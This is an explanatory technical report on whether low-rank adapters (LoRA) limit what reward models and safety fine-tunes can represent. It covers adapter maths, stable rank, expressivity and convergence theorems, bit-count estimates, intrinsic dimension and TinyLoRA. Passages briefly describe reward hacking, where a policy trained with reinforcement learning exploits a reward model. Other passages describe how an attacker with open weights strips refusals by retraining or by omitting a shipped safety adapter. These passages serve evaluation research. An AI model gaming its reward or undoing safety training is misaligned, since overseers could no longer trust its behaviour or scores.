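# Whether low-rank adapters limit what reward models and safety fine-tunes can represent

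## Low-rank adapters, reward models and safety fine-tunes

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way of fine-tuning a large language model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. With LoRA, the developer freezes the original weights, trains a pair of small matrices (a low-rank adapter, or "adapter") alongside each large one, and adds the pair's product to the large matrix. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a survey by Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), describes LoRA as the standard approach to fine-tuning large models. Developers also use it for two kinds of model that matter for safety, reward models and safety fine-tunes. A reward model scores another model's responses, and those scores steer that model's training. A safety fine-tune is a model trained further to refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave safely.

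Teams usually choose adapters to save memory. Li and colleagues give a rule of thumb of about 16 gigabytes of GPU memory per billion parameters for full fine-tuning. By that rule, turning an open model with 8 billion parameters into a reward model, or teaching it to refuse, would take about 128 gigabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card holds. Much of that goes to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, which typically stores two running averages for every weight it trains. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, a team that trains only the adapter needs those averages only for the adapter's weights. The frozen weights still take up memory, which limits the saving. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a Google study, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues trained reward models with adapters using 43%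 to 74% of the peak memory of full fine-tuning, depending on the task.

Low-rank adapters often match full fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, but reward models and refusals can fail in ways that an ordinary test set does not reveal. The team would like to know what it gives up by using adapters for them.

### How an adapter works

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices. Each matrix W takes in a vector x, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far, and returns another vector, Wx. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight update. In full fine-tuning ΔW can be any matrix of the right size. An adapter forces it into this form:

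ΔW = (α/r) BA

If W has m rows and n columns, A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns. The team picks r, the rank, before training. The company Thinking Machines sets it to 32 by default in its fine-tuning service, according to its *LoRA Primer*. The constant α scales the whole update, and dividing by r keeps the update's strength roughly comparable across ranks.

The matrix A first reduces the vector x from thousands of numbers to r. B then turns those r numbers into a correction to the output. Each column of B is one direction in the output space, and the r numbers set how much of each direction to add, so every correction is a mixture of the same r directions. The input side is limited too, because two inputs that A maps to the same r numbers get the same correction, however much they differ otherwise. With n = 4096 and r = 8, an input can vary in at least 4,088 independent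 directions without changing the correction.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. The product BA has rank at most r, so the change ΔW acts in at most r directions. W itself usually acts in far more than r directions, and so does the adapted matrix W + ΔW.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the first training step begins from exactly the original model. If both matrices started at zero, neither could change, because the gradient for each (the signal for how to change it) is proportional to the other. With A random, B changes on the first step, and A can change once B is no longer zero.

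A rank-8 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the matrix's 16,777,216 entries. The count grows in proportion to the rank, so the default rank of 32 gives about 1.6%. At rank 2048, the adapter would have as many trainable numbers as the full matrix but could still change the matrix in only half of its 4096 directions. The evidence on adapters fairly often mixes up the number of parameters and the number of directions.

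The team also chooses which matrices get an adapter, a second restriction that is easy to overlook. A standard transformer block, the repeating unit of these models, has four matrices in its attention part and two in its feed-forward part. Sidahmed and colleagues attached adapters only to the attention matrices, which left the feed-forward weights unchanged. If such a setup gives a disappointing result, the cause might be the low rank or the missing adapters, and one training run is not enough to determine which.

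After training, the team can add BA to W once and discard B and A. The merged model has the same shape and speed as a fully fine-tuned one.

### Singular values and stable rank

Researchers often judge whether an adapter could have replaced full fine-tuning by examining how many directions the full fine-tuning update needed. Plain rank is a poor measure of this because, as Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) point out in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, a tiny change to a matrix can change its rank. Training leaves a little noise in every direction, so a full fine-tuning update will tend to have a very high rank even if nearly all of it lies in three directions.

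Singular values give a finer picture. Any matrix splits into a sum of simple pieces, each of which picks out one input direction, turns it into one output direction and multiplies it by a strength. The strengths are the singular values, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. Take this update to a 3 by 3 matrix:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Its singular values are 4, 2 and 1, and its rank is 3. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value:

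(16 + 4 + 1) / 16 = 21/16 ≈ 1.3

The largest singular value is much larger than the others, so the stable rank is close to 1. If the singular values were 4, 4 and 4, it would be 3. For any nonzero matrix, the stable rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it can stay small while the ordinary rank grows. Ipsen and Saibaba show that if each singular value is half the one before, the stable rank never exceeds 4/3, whatever the size of the matrix.

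The best lower-rank approximation of a matrix keeps the largest singular values and drops the others. A rank-1 adapter could therefore reproduce the 4 in the example but would miss the 2 and the 1, which contribute 5/21, or about 24%, of the sum of the squared singular values. A rank-2 adapter would miss 1/21, or about 5%.

A rank-2 adapter can miss much of an update whose stable rank is 2. For example, an update with one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1 has a stable rank of (100 + 100)/100 = 2. The best rank-2 approximation captures only 101/200 of its squared size, because half of that size is spread across the hundred weak directions. Whether the directions it leaves out matter depends on the inputs. A rare kind of request might produce vectors that lie almost wholly along them, and the approximation would then miss nearly all of the update's effect on that request.

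### Reward models

A language model normally ends in a layer that converts its final internal vector into a score for every possible next word. To build the reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI removed that layer and trained the model to output a single number for a prompt and a response (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common design today, in which a small linear layer takes the internal vector at the end of the response and returns one score. For a model with vectors of length 4096, that layer has about 4,096 weights. Nearly all the computation that determines the score therefore happens earlier, in the matrices that full fine-tuning or an adapter would change.

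The training data are comparisons. A person, or another AI model, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns scores into a probability that the judge picks one response over the other. Write s(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, with y₁ as the response that the judge chose and y₀ as the one the judge rejected. Then

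P(y₁ beats y₀) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₀)

and the loss that training minimises is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log P(y₁ beats y₀) = log(1 + e^(−d))

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred and the loss is 0.13. Equal scores give 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the rejected response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs, and the researchers averaged the loss over those pairs.

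The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, which Sidahmed and colleagues define as the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the score difference d. Two reward models can therefore have identical accuracy even if one separates good from bad responses by 0.1 points and the other by 10, but they would have very different effects on any model trained against them.

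### From reward to policy

The policy is the model that writes responses and is trained against the scores. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. Most developers also subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty is β times a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has drifted from that of a reference model, usually the starting point. Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models who replaced the reward model with automatic checks of the answer often dropped the penalty.

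An adapter can go in the reward model or in the policy, the model that writes responses, and Sidahmed and colleagues used adapters in both. The adapter's rank limits what kind of judgement the reward model's scores can express, and how the policy can change to earn higher scores. These limits could have opposite effects on reward hacking (high reward earned in ways the designers did not intend), so a claim that adapters make it more likely has to specify which model has the adapter. A cruder reward model might be easier to exploit, while a more constrained policy might be less able to exploit it.

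A rank limit also constrains the policy differently from the KL penalty, which restrains how far the policy's responses drift. The rank limit restricts the number of directions in which each matrix can change but not the size of the change, so a rank-1 update with a large singular value can alter a model's responses drastically.

### Safety fine-tunes

A safety fine-tune starts from a model that will answer almost any request. In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, the team collects examples of the behaviour it wants, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, and trains the model to give each word of the example reply a higher probability. The InstructGPT paper cites an early case in which Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned language models on a small dataset chosen to reflect particular values.

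The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and learns from their scores. Sidahmed and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's human preference data about harmlessness, then trained a policy to score highly on it. Some developers use an intermediate method such as direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

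The training method matters when comparing adapters with full fine-tuning, because a rank that is high enough for reinforcement learning may be too low for supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning has to fit particular texts word by word. Reinforcement learning gives the model roughly one score per reply, which carries much less information, and it works on replies that the model already produces.

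### Three questions and four outcomes

"Does low rank limit the model?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

An adapter can represent a solution if some choice of A and B, at the given rank and applied to the given weight matrices, produces the wanted behaviour, whether or not training would find that choice. Full fine-tuning can represent anything the adapter can, because it can set the weights to W + (α/r)BA.

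Even if a good setting of A and B exists, the optimiser may miss it. Thinking Machines report that in some cases very large batches hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and that a higher rank does not help. They attribute this to the way a product of two matrices behaves during training. Li and colleagues draw a related distinction between the rank an adapter allows and the rank training uses, and they measure the latter with stable rank. Full fine-tuning does not necessarily do better, because its extra freedom to find a good solution also lets it memorise chance patterns in the training data.

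Two models can behave identically on the training data for different reasons, so their behavior there doesn't show whether they will hold up on other data. Suppose the more careful answer in a set of comparisons is nearly always the longer one. A reward model that scores answers by care and one that scores them by length will then get nearly the same accuracy, and the difference will appear only when they score a long, careless answer.

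These questions apply to four outcomes, including accuracy and behaviour under distribution shift. Accuracy, the simplest, is measured by pairwise accuracy for a reward model and by attack success rate for a safety fine-tune, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Both are usually measured on data much like the training data. Behaviour under distribution shift is performance on inputs that differ from the training data, such as a new language or a disguised harmful request.

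Studying reward hacking requires training a policy against the reward model, because evaluation on a fixed test set involves no search for the reward model's mistakes. Researchers train the policy for progressively longer and watch for overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. Detecting this requires a separate measure of true quality.

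Ease of removal is how easily someone who has the released weights can undo the safety fine-tune. Anyone with a copy of an open model can fine-tune it again on harmful examples. Researchers simulate this and count how many examples or training steps it takes to push the attack success rate back up. In these experiments, both the developer adding refusals and the attacker removing them can use adapters. If the developer ships the safety adapter as a separate file, the attacker can leave it out and doesn't need to retrain the model.

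## What a rank limit rules out in theory

For very simple networks, theory can determine exactly whether an adapter can represent a solution. For transformers, it gives ranks that are high enough to guarantee that an adapter can, but it rarely shows that a lower rank fails.

### Linear networks

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, start with a network that only multiplies its input by L square matrices, one after another. The target is a single matrix W*, and the developer may add an adapter of rank R to each of the L frozen matrices. Write E for the gap between the target and the frozen model:

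E = W* − W_L ⋯ W₂W₁

The smallest error that any choice of adapters can achieve is then

σ_(RL+1)(E)

which is singular value number RL + 1 of the gap, counting from the largest. "Error" here means the largest mistake the adapted model makes on any input of length 1.

For a single matrix, a rank-R adapter would leave singular value number R + 1. The factor L appears because ranks add up across layers. With two layers, the adapters change the product by

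(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) − W₂W₁ = ΔW₂(W₁ + ΔW₁) + W₂ΔW₁

Each term on the right contains a factor of rank at most R, so each term has rank at most R and their sum has rank at most 2R. With L layers, the total change has rank at most RL, so no set of adapters can approximate E better than the best rank-RL matrix does. To show that adapters can match that matrix, Zeng and Lee split it into L pieces of rank R and give one piece to each layer. In the two-layer case, with pieces E₁ and E₂, they set ΔW₁ = W₂⁻¹E₁ and ΔW₂ = E₂(W₁ + ΔW₁)⁻¹. The existence of these inverses is an assumption of the theorem, and it holds with probability 1 for randomly drawn matrices.

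Suppose the gap has rank 32 and the network has 4 layers. Rank-8 adapters can then match the target exactly, since 4 × 8 = 32. Rank-7 adapters cover 28 directions and leave an error equal to the gap's 29th singular value, which could be tiny or large. If the gap instead has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, rank-1 adapters reduce the error from 10 to 1. The error stays at 1 through rank 25 and falls to zero at rank 26.

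A low rank can also exclude a change that is simple to describe. In a one-layer model, for example, the target update might add a tenth of the input to the output. This update acts equally in every direction, so for 4096-dimensional vectors it has rank 4096, and all its singular values are 0.1. A rank-32 adapter leaves a worst-case error of 0.1, the same as with no adapter.

### Transformers

Real networks apply a nonlinear function between their matrices. Zeng and Lee start with fully connected networks that use the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They make the bias terms (constants added after each matrix) so large that the ReLU receives no negative numbers, so a group of layers acts as a linear network. Each group can then match one layer of the target. If the frozen network is four times as deep as the target, a rank of a quarter of the width is enough to match the whole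 target, even if the frozen weights are random. The adapters then contain about twice as many trainable numbers as the whole target model.

In simulations with networks of width 16, the error came close to zero at the predicted rank of 8, and frozen models that started nearer the target needed a lower rank. At lower ranks, ordinary gradient training of the ReLU networks found better adapters than the ones in the proof. The ranks in the nonlinear theorems are therefore sufficient but not always necessary.

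Which layers are adapted also matters. Zeng and Lee prove that if a network has random weights and its first layer stays frozen, no retraining of the later layers can make it match even a one-layer target, because the first layer maps some different inputs to the same vector and the later layers cannot separate them. A pretrained model's early layers are far better than random ones, but adapting only the last few layers of a reward model carries a milder version of the same risk.

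For transformers, Zeng and Lee compare a frozen model with a target of the same size. They define a "functionality gap" for each block, which measures how many directions separate the two models there. Adapters whose rank is half the largest gap can make the frozen model match the target exactly on every input. Most of these adapters go on the attention matrices. Half the gap is enough because ranks add up here too. Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so two adapters of rank R can close a gap of rank 2R. The gap cannot exceed the embedding size, the length of the model's internal vectors, so a rank of half the embedding size is enough for any target of that size.

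For a transformer with an embedding size of 4096, Zeng and Lee's sufficient rank is 2048, at which an adapter no longer saves any parameters. The bound is this high because it has to cover every target, including a model of the same size trained from scratch on DNA sequences. A team teaching a chat model to refuse wants a much smaller change. The size of the gap between the original model and the target would be more useful to that team, but the theorem measures it as a plain rank, which noise inflates. The proof also omits skip connections, which carry each block's input past the block in real transformers, and assumes that bias terms are trained along with the adapters. Most importantly, Zeng and Lee give no error estimate for transformers below the sufficient rank, so their theorem doesn't show that rank 32, or even rank 1, is too low for a reward model or a safety fine-tune.

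Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, does bound the error at low ranks, though only for the attention probabilities of one head. The target there is a known, unrestricted update Δ to the query matrix. The part that a rank-r adapter must miss is

T_r = the sum of the squared singular values of G^(1/2) Δ Σ^(1/2) after the first r

where Σ records how strongly the task's inputs point in each direction, and G how strongly each output direction affects the attention scores. When inputs and keys vary independently, the best rank-r adapter has an average error of at most T_r/4, measured as a KL divergence between the two sets of attention probabilities. There is also a lower bound, but in one worked case the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of about 20,000. Neither bound carries over to the model's final output.

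The weighting by Σ is more useful than the constants because it quantifies how much the required rank depends on the inputs. Suppose the target update has a strong direction (singular value 10) that matters for 1 prompt in 1,000 and a weak one (singular value 1) that matters for every prompt. Ignoring G, the strong direction contributes 10² × 0.001 = 0.1 to the weighted total and the weak one contributes 1, so the best rank-1 adapter keeps the weak direction and drops the strong one. If attackers then send the rare kind of prompt one time in ten, the dropped direction's contribution grows from 0.1 to 10.

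### Fine-tuning that stays close to the starting weights

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. If the change is small enough, the model's output is nearly linear in the update:

f(W + ΔW) ≈ f(W) + ⟨∇f(W), ΔW⟩

The last term multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the update and adds up the products. The model can be arbitrarily complicated, since only its dependence on the small update has to be linear. Researchers call this setting the neural tangent kernel regime. The kernel is a table containing the inner product of the gradients for each pair of examples. That inner product determines how far a training step on one example moves the prediction on the other.

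*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi et al., 2022) proves that in this regime an adapter of sufficient rank has approximately the same kernel as full fine-tuning. Only B changes on the first step, and its gradient is the full fine-tuning gradient multiplied by the random matrix A. Random projections that keep enough dimensions nearly preserve inner products, and therefore the kernel, so training with the adapter follows nearly the same course as full fine-tuning. The rank this argument needs can be high, though, because it grows with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error, so a tenfold smaller tolerance requires a hundredfold higher rank.

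The theorem is useful only where fine-tuning is nearly linear. Malladi and colleagues tested for this in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using 14 classification tasks phrased as fill-in-the-blank prompts, with 16 or 64 examples per label. Eight of the tasks consistently behaved as the kernel theory predicts. A task counted as linear if its linearised model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, which is a fairly generous threshold. Five tasks, including question classification and two large inference datasets, consistently failed.

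Their explanation for the successes is that a well-phrased prompt turns the task into something the pretrained model can almost do already, so the weights barely need to move. This explanation cannot apply to a model with a new, randomly initialised output layer, because its first predictions are arbitrary. Reward models usually have such a layer, which makes them a doubtful case for this explanation. A safety fine-tune keeps the original output layer, so it may fit the theory better, at least if the starting model can already phrase a refusal.

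Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, derive an exact condition on the rank. Let N be the number of training examples and K the number of outputs per example. In the near-linear regime, the training loss depends on the update only through KN predictions. They prove two things:

- Full fine-tuning has an optimal solution of some rank r with r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN.
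- If an adapter's rank satisfies r(r + 1)/2 > KN, its training loss has no spurious local minima, meaning no places where training can settle without having reached the best loss.

The expression r(r + 1)/2 comes from embedding the update in a larger symmetric matrix, where a solution of rank r can vary in that many independent ways. If this number exceeds the number of predictions, the solution can be changed in some way that leaves every prediction unchanged, and making that change large enough lowers the rank without making the solution worse. Repeating this step lowers the rank until the first inequality holds.

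A reward model's loss depends only on the score difference, a single number that is also nearly linear in the update, so 10,000 comparisons give K = 1 and KN = 10,000. There is an optimal solution of rank at most 140, because 140 × 141/2 = 9,870 is below 10,000, and an adapter of rank 141 has no spurious minima, because 141 × 142/2 = 10,011 is above it. At the common default of rank 32, the guarantee of no spurious minima covers at most 527 comparisons, because 32 × 33/2 = 528.

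A rank-32 reward model may be able to handle more than 527 comparisons, because the condition is sufficient and Jang and colleagues leave lower bounds on the necessary rank to future work. The condition is also the same whether the team adapts one matrix or two hundred, although every extra adapter gives training more ways to fit the data. The second result strictly applies to a loss with a small random term added, which ordinary training lacks, but Jang and colleagues argue that it still describes the typical case.

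The same formula isn't useful for a safety fine-tune, because a language model produces one output for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary at every position. A hundred refusals of 50 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 100,000, give KN = 500 million and a required rank of about 31,600, which is several times the maximum rank of a 4096 by 4096 matrix.

Jang and colleagues trained a linearised RoBERTa-base on six language tasks. They kept the problem small, with 32 examples and two outputs, for which the threshold is rank 11. Adapters and full fine-tuning reached the same final loss, but lower-rank adapters took longer to reach it. They suspect that a low rank creates flat regions where training slows. If they are right, a team that stops every run after the same number of steps could mistake slow training for a lack of capacity.

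### Results without the near-linear assumption

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) drop the linear approximation in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*. They assume instead that full fine-tuning has a low-rank optimum, that the adapter's rank is at least as high, and that the loss is well behaved near that optimum. Training then ends either at an optimal solution or at a bad one whose update has high rank and large magnitude. A bad solution should be easy to notice, since it also generalises poorly in their experiments. They argue that training is unlikely to end at one, because the adapter's update starts at zero and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, keeps it small.

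They also checked whether the low-rank optimum exists, and the answer depended almost entirely on weight decay. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews that a model must label positive or negative, they found these ranks for the optimum:

| Weight decay | Highest rank in any matrix |
|---|---|
| 0 | 749 |
| 0.001 | 107 |
| 0.005 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1 |

The task and the model are the same in every row, so the rank a task "needs" depends on which of its many solutions is meant. An unrestricted run may end at an update of rank 749 even though a rank-5 solution would do almost as well, so the update's high rank is not evidence that an adapter would fail. However, the penalty changes the objective, and at 0.1 the rank-1 optimum might fit the data worse.

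*How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains low-rank optima differently. If the layers before an adapted matrix stay frozen, the update affects the training loss only through its effect on the vectors those layers produce. Any part of the update that has no effect on these vectors doesn't change the training loss, so a penalty like the one weight decay creates removes it. For a query matrix in one attention head, the optimal update needs a rank no higher than the head's dimension, which is 128 in the model the paper tests.

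That model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they adapted a single query block in one head of layers 7 and 8, with everything else frozen. On three classification tasks, adapters below the estimated threshold ended with a visibly worse training loss, while those at or above it ended close to full fine-tuning. This is direct evidence that too low a rank can hurt, but the set-up makes harm unusually likely. If every matrix had an adapter, other layers could make up for what one query block lacks.

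### Counting bits

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates how much information training supplies and compares it with how much an adapter can store, rather than analyzing which functions the adapter can represent.

LoRA Without Regret uses policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method in which each update makes a whole response more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the average. The reward affects the update only through this comparison, so if the answer is simply right or wrong, each episode supplies about one bit, even when the response has thousands of tokens. The paper's maths run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 3 million trainable parameters. Earlier work estimates that a network can store about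 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 19 times what the run supplied. By this estimate rank 1 should be enough, and it was in the paper's maths runs.

The estimate of one bit per episode is for right-or-wrong rewards. If training can distinguish B levels of reward, an episode supplies at most log₂ B bits. A reward model's scores might have 256 meaningful levels, which would raise the limit to 8 bits per episode. A run of the same size would then supply at most about 2.6 million bits, still less than half of what the rank-1 adapter could hold. Thinking Machines also note that the limit applies to policy gradient algorithms and may not apply to others, which could learn more from each episode.

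They do not apply the count to preference labels, but doing so is simple. A judge who picks one of two responses supplies at most one bit, so 10,000 comparisons supply at most 10,000 bits, about a six-hundredth of the rank-1 adapter's estimated storage. A million comparisons would fill only a sixth of it. The true figures are lower because the model can already predict some choices. A label it could predict with 90% confidence adds only 0.47 bits on average. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons but at most 18.5 bits, because there are only 362,880 possible orders. The text of the responses adds nothing to the total, because a reward model does not have to reproduce it.

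Refusal demonstrations carry more information, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce their text. Thinking Machines put typical language data at about 1 bit per token, so 1,000 refusals of 100 tokens would supply 100,000 bits. 100,000 refusals would supply 10 million, more than the rank-1 adapter could hold but within the capacity of a rank-2 adapter. These figures are almost certainly large overestimates, because refusals are repetitive. Once the model has learned the stock opening and the usual offer of other help, most later tokens are predictable and carry very little information. Much of the remaining information is the decision whether to refuse, which is at most one bit per request.

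For 10,000 comparisons, the bit count suggests that rank 1 is ample, while the theorem by Jang and colleagues requires rank 141. These results are compatible because the theorem guarantees that training has no bad solution to get stuck in, which is a much stronger property than having enough capacity to store the labels.

### From capacity to correct behaviour

A rank limit restricts how many independent directions an update can act in, which the bit count does not capture because it only measures how much the parameters can store. For example, the update that adds a tenth of a layer's input to its output takes one number to describe, yet a rank-32 adapter with hundreds of thousands of parameters cannot approximate it. Such cases seldom matter in practice, probably because a deep network has other ways to get the same behaviour, but the bit count alone does not rule them out.

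A rank high enough to represent a solution also doesn't guarantee that training finds it. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) notes that Zeng and Lee don't analyse any training algorithm. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues prove that for any adapter rank of 2 or more, some loss functions have a bad local minimum where both adapter matrices are zero. Training that reached this point would leave the original model unchanged, and raising the rank would not help. They constructed these loss functions for the proof, so the result rules out a general guarantee but does not suggest that ordinary reward-model training gets stuck there.

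Spare capacity does not ensure that a reward model will generalise. An adapter with room for 6 million bits could in principle memorise 10,000 preference labels, even if the labels were random. A low rank therefore does not force the model to learn the judges' actual standard, and a good fit to the training comparisons does not show that it has. Thinking Machines say that sufficient capacity also guarantees nothing about how many examples are needed to learn a task.

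Some theory links rank to the number of examples. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) cites an upper bound on the excess error on new data for one variant of LoRA. The bound grows with √(rd/n), where r is the rank, d the width of the matrix and n the number of examples. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 doubles the bound unless the number of examples also quadruples. This suggests that a lower rank could make a reward model more accurate when labels are scarce.

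Jang and colleagues derive a bound on the excess error of their low-rank solution that does not include the rank. In the near-linear regime, the bound shrinks as √N grows, and it increases with the size of the ideal update, measured as the sum of its singular values. It therefore depends on how far the model has to move rather than in how many directions. Both bounds apply to new examples from the same source as the training data, so neither covers a reward model given text in a new language or a safety fine-tune given a disguised request.

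## Measurements of how few parameters fine-tuning needs

Researchers can also estimate how many trainable parameters fine-tuning needs by allowing very few and checking whether training still works. The standard experiment, which is older than LoRA, limits the number of trainable parameters rather than the rank.

### Training in a random subspace

A model with D weights is a point in a D-dimensional space, and training moves that point. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, let it move in only d directions. They write the weights as

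θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ holds the starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that all start at zero. Training adjusts only z, and each number in z moves all the weights at once, in fixed random proportions. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the model normally and record its performance.
2. Pick a small d, draw P at random and train z.
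3. Raise d and repeat until the restricted model reaches 90% of the normal model's performance.

The value of d at that point is the measured intrinsic dimension.

A toy problem illustrates what this number means: choose 1,000 numbers so that the first hundred sum to 1, the second hundred sum to 2, and so on up to 10. A solution has to meet ten conditions, so the solutions form a flat 990-dimensional set. A random subspace almost surely misses that set if it has fewer than ten dimensions, and almost surely meets it otherwise. As expected, Li and colleagues found solutions once the subspace had ten dimensions (d = 10). The intrinsic dimension here is ten, the number of conditions training has to satisfy, regardless of how many weights are available.

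Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, define intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability 1. This is stricter than the experiment, because if all the solutions lie in a bounded region, a random plane always has some chance of missing them, and the definition gives the full D even for an easy task. They suggest looser versions that tolerate some misses or some error, much as the 90% rule does.

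On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Li and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of about 750 for a network with 199,210 weights. They then shuffled the labels so that a network could only memorise them. A larger network needed 750 parameters to learn the true labels and 190,000 to memorise the shuffled ones, or 3.8 per label. Preference data mix a shared standard with judges' mistakes, so a model fine-tuned with very few parameters might learn the standard without the mistakes. It would probably also fail to learn correct but unusual judgements.

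### Pretrained language models

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, ran the experiment with pretrained weights as θ₀. RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million parameters, needed only 207 trainable numbers on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. It needed 774 on QQP, a similar task with questions. QQP has about a hundred times as many training examples as MRPC (363,000 against 3,700), but its intrinsic dimension was less than four times as high.

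Aghajanyan and colleagues retrained the smaller RoBERTa-Base from scratch, measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps, and found that it kept falling as pretraining continued. Larger models also tended to need fewer parameters. A better pretrained model may already contain more of what the task requires, which would explain these results. *The Goldilocks Zone*, a study of how networks should be initialised, also found that intrinsic dimension depends on the starting weights. The figure of 207 is therefore specific to RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, and a reward model built on a stronger base might need fewer parameters than one built on a weaker base.

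They also derive a generalisation bound. With m training examples, the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most an amount of order

√(d/m)

The bound is about 0.24 for MRPC and 0.05 for QQP, ignoring an unspecified constant. It does not depend on the size of the pretrained model, which helps explain why a huge model can learn from a few thousand examples without memorising them. But it covers only models trained inside the subspace, so it guarantees nothing for full fine-tuning or ordinary adapters.

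All of these language tasks were classification. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) used a more memory-efficient method to measure a task that involves writing text. Classifying pairs of sentences with RoBERTa took 8,192 dimensions, in line with the earlier work. Summarising news articles with BART, another pretrained model, took 17 to 34 million dimensions when summaries were scored by the single words they shared with a reference, and about 134 million, the whole model, when they were scored by shared word pairs. Refusal demonstrations are also text the model has to write, but they are much more repetitive than news summaries, so their intrinsic dimension could fall almost anywhere between these extremes.

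### TinyLoRA

Even a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million trainable parameters, because the adapter's matrices must match the model's width. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, February 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which removes this minimum.

TinyLoRA takes its directions from the frozen weight matrix W. It keeps the r strongest input and output directions of W, written as the matrices V and U, with their singular values in Σ. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains only a small r by r matrix R between them:

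W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

With r = 2, which Morris and colleagues used in their main experiments, R has four entries. TinyLoRA shrinks this further by building R from fixed random matrices:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + ⋯ + v_uP_u

Only the numbers v₁ to v_u are trainable. A model can have hundreds of weight matrices, so even one number per matrix can mean hundreds of trainable numbers. TinyLoRA reduces this total by letting many matrices share the same numbers, and in the extreme case the whole model shares just one.

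Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. For each adapter size, they tried several learning rates and kept the best one.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, while supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. This difference fits the bit counts for the two kinds of training. Morris and colleagues add that a demonstration doesn't show which of its words matter, so the model has to learn them all.

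The gain from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much the model learned from training the 13 parameters. In a second set of experiments by the same researchers, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. The two baselines may differ because of the prompt or the scoring, in which case part of the first gain could come from the model learning to present its answers properly. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training mostly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer.

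For the second set of experiments, they trained on 8,523 hard competition problems and tested on six benchmarks. The table gives the average and three of the six scores, in percent:

| Trained parameters | Average of six | MATH500 | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 25.7 | 3.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 | 74.6 | 27.1 | 16.0 |
| 196 | 53.2 | 76.6 | 37.1 | 16.7 |
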